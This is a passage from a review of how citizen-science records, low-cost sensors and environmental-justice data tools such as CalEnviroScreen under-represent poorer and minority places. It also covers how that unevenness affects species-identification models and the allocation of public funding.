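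Both could be right. A farmer might use a chatbot to write to the bank and still see no point in software that tells him how much fertiliser to spread. In the Purdue survey, 85% thought recommendations from data-driven tools would sometimes or often be hard to follow.

Joosse (2024), in *Building Trust in AI Farming Tools*, describes an earlier survey of 312 corn and soybean farmers in South Dakota. They rated their agreement with statements about software that gives farming advice, such as "There is not enough clarity and transparency about data collection terms and conditions". The researchers sorted them into four groups:

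- **70%** worried about cost, data security and their own lack of knowledge, and somewhat less about whether the advice was any good.
- **22%** were highly concerned about all four.
- **6%** felt they knew enough about the tools but were very concerned about security.
- **2%** had few concerns.

The statements Joosse quotes all describe problems, and people tend to agree with survey statements, so the real level of worry may be lower than reported.

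Few of these surveys mention regulators. In one that did, from about 2018, 78% of farmers were concerned or extremely concerned about who could access their data and whether it could be used for regulatory purposes, according to the trade publication Precision Farming Dealer. The figure was 77% when the Farm Bureau asked the same question in 2016. The question combines two worries, so the figures don't separate farmers who feared regulators from those who feared only companies, such as seed suppliers. *Survey Highlights Farmers’ Belief in Data Ownership and Collaborative Data Use*, which reports a survey for the research consortium NASA Acres, also mentions farmers' fear that others could use their data against them.

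These answers concern data that farmers choose to share, such as yield records given to a software company, whereas satellites can monitor their fields without permission. The surveys therefore probably understate how strongly farmers would feel about satellite enforcement. They also provide little evidence about its specific annoyances, such as the repeated photo requests that Italian farmers complained about.

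### Who volunteers

Joyner and colleagues estimate from their 2021 survey that about 14% of Americans have taken part in citizen science. After adjusting for age, race, gender and occupation, the odds of having joined several projects were 2.8 times as high for people with a graduate degree as for people without a college degree. For example, if 10% of people without a college degree had joined several projects, about 24% of people with a graduate degree would have done so.

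The odds were also lower for Hispanic people (0.57 times those of white people) and Asian people (0.42 times). Black people's odds were lower too, but that difference could be due to chance.

*The role of intrinsic motivation in sustaining citizen science participation* (Allf and Larson, 2025) examines an attempt to reach people other than the usual volunteers. SciStarter, a website that lists citizen science projects, set up a page for the staff volunteering programme of a large, unnamed US company. Between November 2019 and August 2022, 13,425 employees, about 11% of the workforce, gave 31,143 hours to 49 projects. The table compares survey respondents from the programme with typical SciStarter volunteers and the US population.

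| | Typical SciStarter volunteers | Company volunteers | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88% | 60% | 58% |
| Black | 3% | 12% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| Asian | 2% | 12% | 6% |
| Women | 69% | 55% | 50% |
| Aged 65 or over | 18% | 2% | 17% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 53% | 28% | 14% |
| No college degree | 9% | 19% | 56% |
| Works in science or technology | 48% | 62% | 7% |

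The racial mix of the company's volunteers was much closer to the population's, but people without a degree were still badly under-represented and there were almost no retired people. Any scheme that recruits through employers will miss people without jobs. The figures are also less reliable than they look, because only 388 employees gave usable answers to the survey, about 3% of the number who volunteered, and between 19% and 31% of the volunteers in the table skipped each of these questions.

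About 62% of the employees who joined contributed just once, and the median volunteer gave one hour. Among those surveyed, Black volunteers gave about 25% fewer hours than white volunteers with similar characteristics. People who said they took part out of guilt, obligation or pressure from colleagues also gave fewer hours. Only 22% of the hours went to projects on ecology and the environment, while 53% went to health projects.

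The sources disagree about age and gender. Most SciStarter volunteers are women, and the share over 65 is about the same as in the general population. In the survey by Joyner and colleagues, men were more likely to have joined several projects and people over 50 were much less likely. That survey used an online panel and counted any kind of research, including engineering, which may explain the difference. Both sources found the same pattern for education, so that finding is the most reliable of the three.

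Neither survey included a question about income. Allf and Larson cite earlier work showing that volunteers tend to be relatively affluent, and mention a bird project in southern Africa in which more than 99% of participants were white. The places where people put their sensors provide better evidence about affluence.

### Signing up and doing nothing

Earthworm Watch, a British project, asked everyone at registration why they wanted to join. Burton, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Who watches the worms?*, therefore had answers from people who signed up and did nothing as well as from volunteers who took part. Volunteers dug two small pits, brought the worms up with mustard and counted them, which took about an hour. Of the 1,678 people who registered, only 214 sent in any results.

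Age, gender and stated motives did not predict who would finish, and neither did receiving a free pack by post with the instructions, mustard and vinegar. The packs may still have helped some people, because participants chose whether to order one or download the instructions, and those without mustard at home may have been more likely to order. People who had heard about the earthworm project at an event or from its staff were more likely to finish, but they may have been keener to begin with.

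Burton and colleagues did not ask the other 1,464 people what had stopped them. Some may have lost interest, and others may have had no garden. People who never registered are even harder to study, although the British government survey gives some hints. It found that 23% of adults felt that science was not for them, and that 59% of disabled adults could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 82% of other adults. A project that works only through an app will lose some of these people before its organisers can survey them.

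### Places with few records

In *On the distribution of low-cost PM2.5 sensors in the US* (2021), deSouza and Kinney examined where American households had installed a widely used private sensor for fine particles. The census tracts (districts of about 4,000 people) with these sensors were richer, whiter and more educated than both the country as a whole and the tracts with official monitors. They also generally had cleaner air than the tracts with official monitors. The price of a sensor probably explains part of this pattern, and home ownership, a reliable internet connection or an interest in air quality might too, but the sensors' locations alone can't separate these causes.

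Bird records show a similar pattern. In the 1930s a US government agency graded city neighbourhoods by the supposed risk of lending there, and marked down those where many Black people or immigrants lived. Ellis-Soto, Chapman and Locke (2023), in *Historical redlining is associated with increasing geographical disparities in bird biodiversity sampling*, compared these grades with bird records in 195 cities. The lowest-graded neighbourhoods still have the sparsest records, and the disparity between grades grew by 35.6% over 20 years.

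Few birdwatchers will have seen the old maps, so any effect on them must be indirect. They may prefer streets with more trees, live in other parts of town or feel unwelcome, but the study can't show which.

Models trained on such records reproduce the gaps in them. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same birds, but birdwatchers make 200 visits to the first and 20 to the second. On each visit they have a one in ten chance of recording a goldfinch and a one in fifty chance of recording a rarer bird.

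| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 200 | 20 |
| Expected goldfinch records | 20 | 2 |
| Chance that nobody records the rarer bird | 2% | 67% |

A model that learns only from the records will estimate that goldfinches are ten times as common in the first neighbourhood as in the second. If it also has the number of visits, it can correct this, since both places have one record for every ten visits. But it can't correct for the rarer bird, which is probably missing from the second neighbourhood's records. Officials who check such records before approving a building, as they do in Sweden, would not know to protect it there.

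The photographs that train identification models are just as uneven. In *DivShift*, Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) studied about 7.3 million plant photographs that iNaturalist users took along the west coast of North America. Wilderness makes up about 48% of the land in that region, but only 2% of the photographs were taken there by one of the paper's counts, and 6% by another.

To measure the effect, they divided the photographs into pairs of groups, such as those from wilderness and those from land that people have heavily altered. They trained a small model on one group and tested it on new photographs from both. A model trained in California was 29 percentage points less accurate in British Columbia than in California, and 40 points less accurate in Baja California Sur, Mexico.

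Having a large amount of training data often made up for the data coming from the wrong place. On wilderness photographs, the model trained on altered land beat the one trained on the few wilderness pictures, except on the rarest species. On those, which conservation officials will often care about most, it scored 11%, against 18% for the wilderness model.

Sierra and colleagues were encouraged that accuracy fell by less than the difference in species between the groups would suggest. That comparison is loose, because the difference in species is a statistical distance on a scale from 0 to 1, while the fall in accuracy is in percentage points. They also tested each model only on species in its training photographs, which leaves out plants that nobody had photographed. They compared landscapes and states, so the study can't show how much less accurate the models are in a poor neighbourhood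 than in a rich one in the same city.

### Whose burden counts in California

California uses a map of environmental burden to decide where some public money goes. The tool behind it, CalEnviroScreen, is a fixed formula and involves no machine learning, but it raises the same question of whose problems the data record. It works in three steps:

1. It ranks every census tract in the state on indicators such as diesel pollution, unemployment and emergency visits for asthma. Version 4.0, from 2021, has 21 of them.
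2. It combines the ranks into two scores of up to 10, one for pollution and one for how vulnerable the residents are.
3. It multiplies the two scores.

California counts the highest-scoring quarter of tracts as disadvantaged, and the law reserves part of the state's carbon market revenue for these communities.

Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating allocative tradeoffs and harms in an environmental justice data tool*, rebuilt the model from public data and varied choices that its designers could reasonably have made differently. About 16% of tracts could gain or lose their status depending on those choices. They estimated that the status increases a tract's funding by 104% (plausible range 62% to 145%), or $2.08 billion in total over four years. They also warned that someone could manipulate the model by choosing a version that favoured particular places.

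The choice between multiplying and averaging scores can decide which places get funding, and neither method is obviously wrong. In an invented example, one tract scores 9 for pollution and 4 for vulnerability, and another scores 6 and 6.2. Multiplying gives 36 and 37.2, so the second tract ranks higher. Averaging gives 6.5 and 6.1, so the first ranks higher. If the funding cut-off falls between the two tracts, only the higher-ranked one gets the money.

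The indicators have gaps too. A count of emergency visits for asthma leaves out people with asthma who avoid the hospital because they have no insurance or fear the bill. A tract with many such people would look healthier than it is, much as the second neighbourhood in the bird example seems to have fewer birds.

California had already dealt with part of the problem in 2022, when it updated its list of disadvantaged tracts for version 4.0. The state kept about 300 tracts that had qualified under the previous version but no longer scored high enough. It also added land under the control of federally recognised tribes, and some heavily polluted tracts that had no overall score because data were missing. Keeping tracts on the list protects them from losing money when the formula changes, but it doesn't help a tract that has never qualified but would have under an equally reasonable formula.

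The audit was possible because California publishes the tool's data and method. Few residents will read the files, but some may benefit because seven researchers did. This is a good argument for accessibility, whether or not it raises trust.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Some remedies start with recruitment. Allf and Larson point to a rainwater project in Arizona that reached a varied group of people partly through *promotoras*, community health workers whom residents already knew. Similarly, personal contact was associated with a higher completion rate in Earthworm Watch. But neither project randomly assigned people or places to a method, so it is unclear how much difference the contact itself made.

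Others try to collect a lot of records quickly. The City Nature Challenge, an annual event on iNaturalist, has people compete over a few days to photograph as many species as they can. It supplied less than 6% of the observations that Sierra and colleagues used, but these covered more than half of the species. A model trained only on the Challenge's photographs still did badly on the rest of the year, with accuracy 18 points lower. One good weekend in a neglected neighbourhood would show which species live there, but would probably produce too few pictures of each for a model to learn from.

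Developers can also rebalance the photographs they already have. When Sierra and colleagues used at most 300 pictures of each common species, average accuracy rose from 24.7% to 26.6% on rare species but fell from 70.9% to 55.0% on the most common ones. That trade-off might suit an agency looking for endangered plants but would not suit one tracking a common invasive weed. Rebalancing by species doesn't correct uneven coverage of places, and resampling can't add missing photographs.

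Sierra and colleagues suggest that developers consider discarding records from people with fewer than 50 verified observations, which could work against efforts to broaden participation. Models trained on those people's photographs did much worse than models trained on photographs from people with more than 1,000 verified observations. The experienced users had also supplied about three and a half times as many usable photographs, which may explain some of the difference. A project that recruited through employers and followed this advice would probably throw away most of what its new volunteers sent in. Asking an experienced volunteer to check those photographs would take more work but would keep the records, and Sierra and colleagues did not test it.
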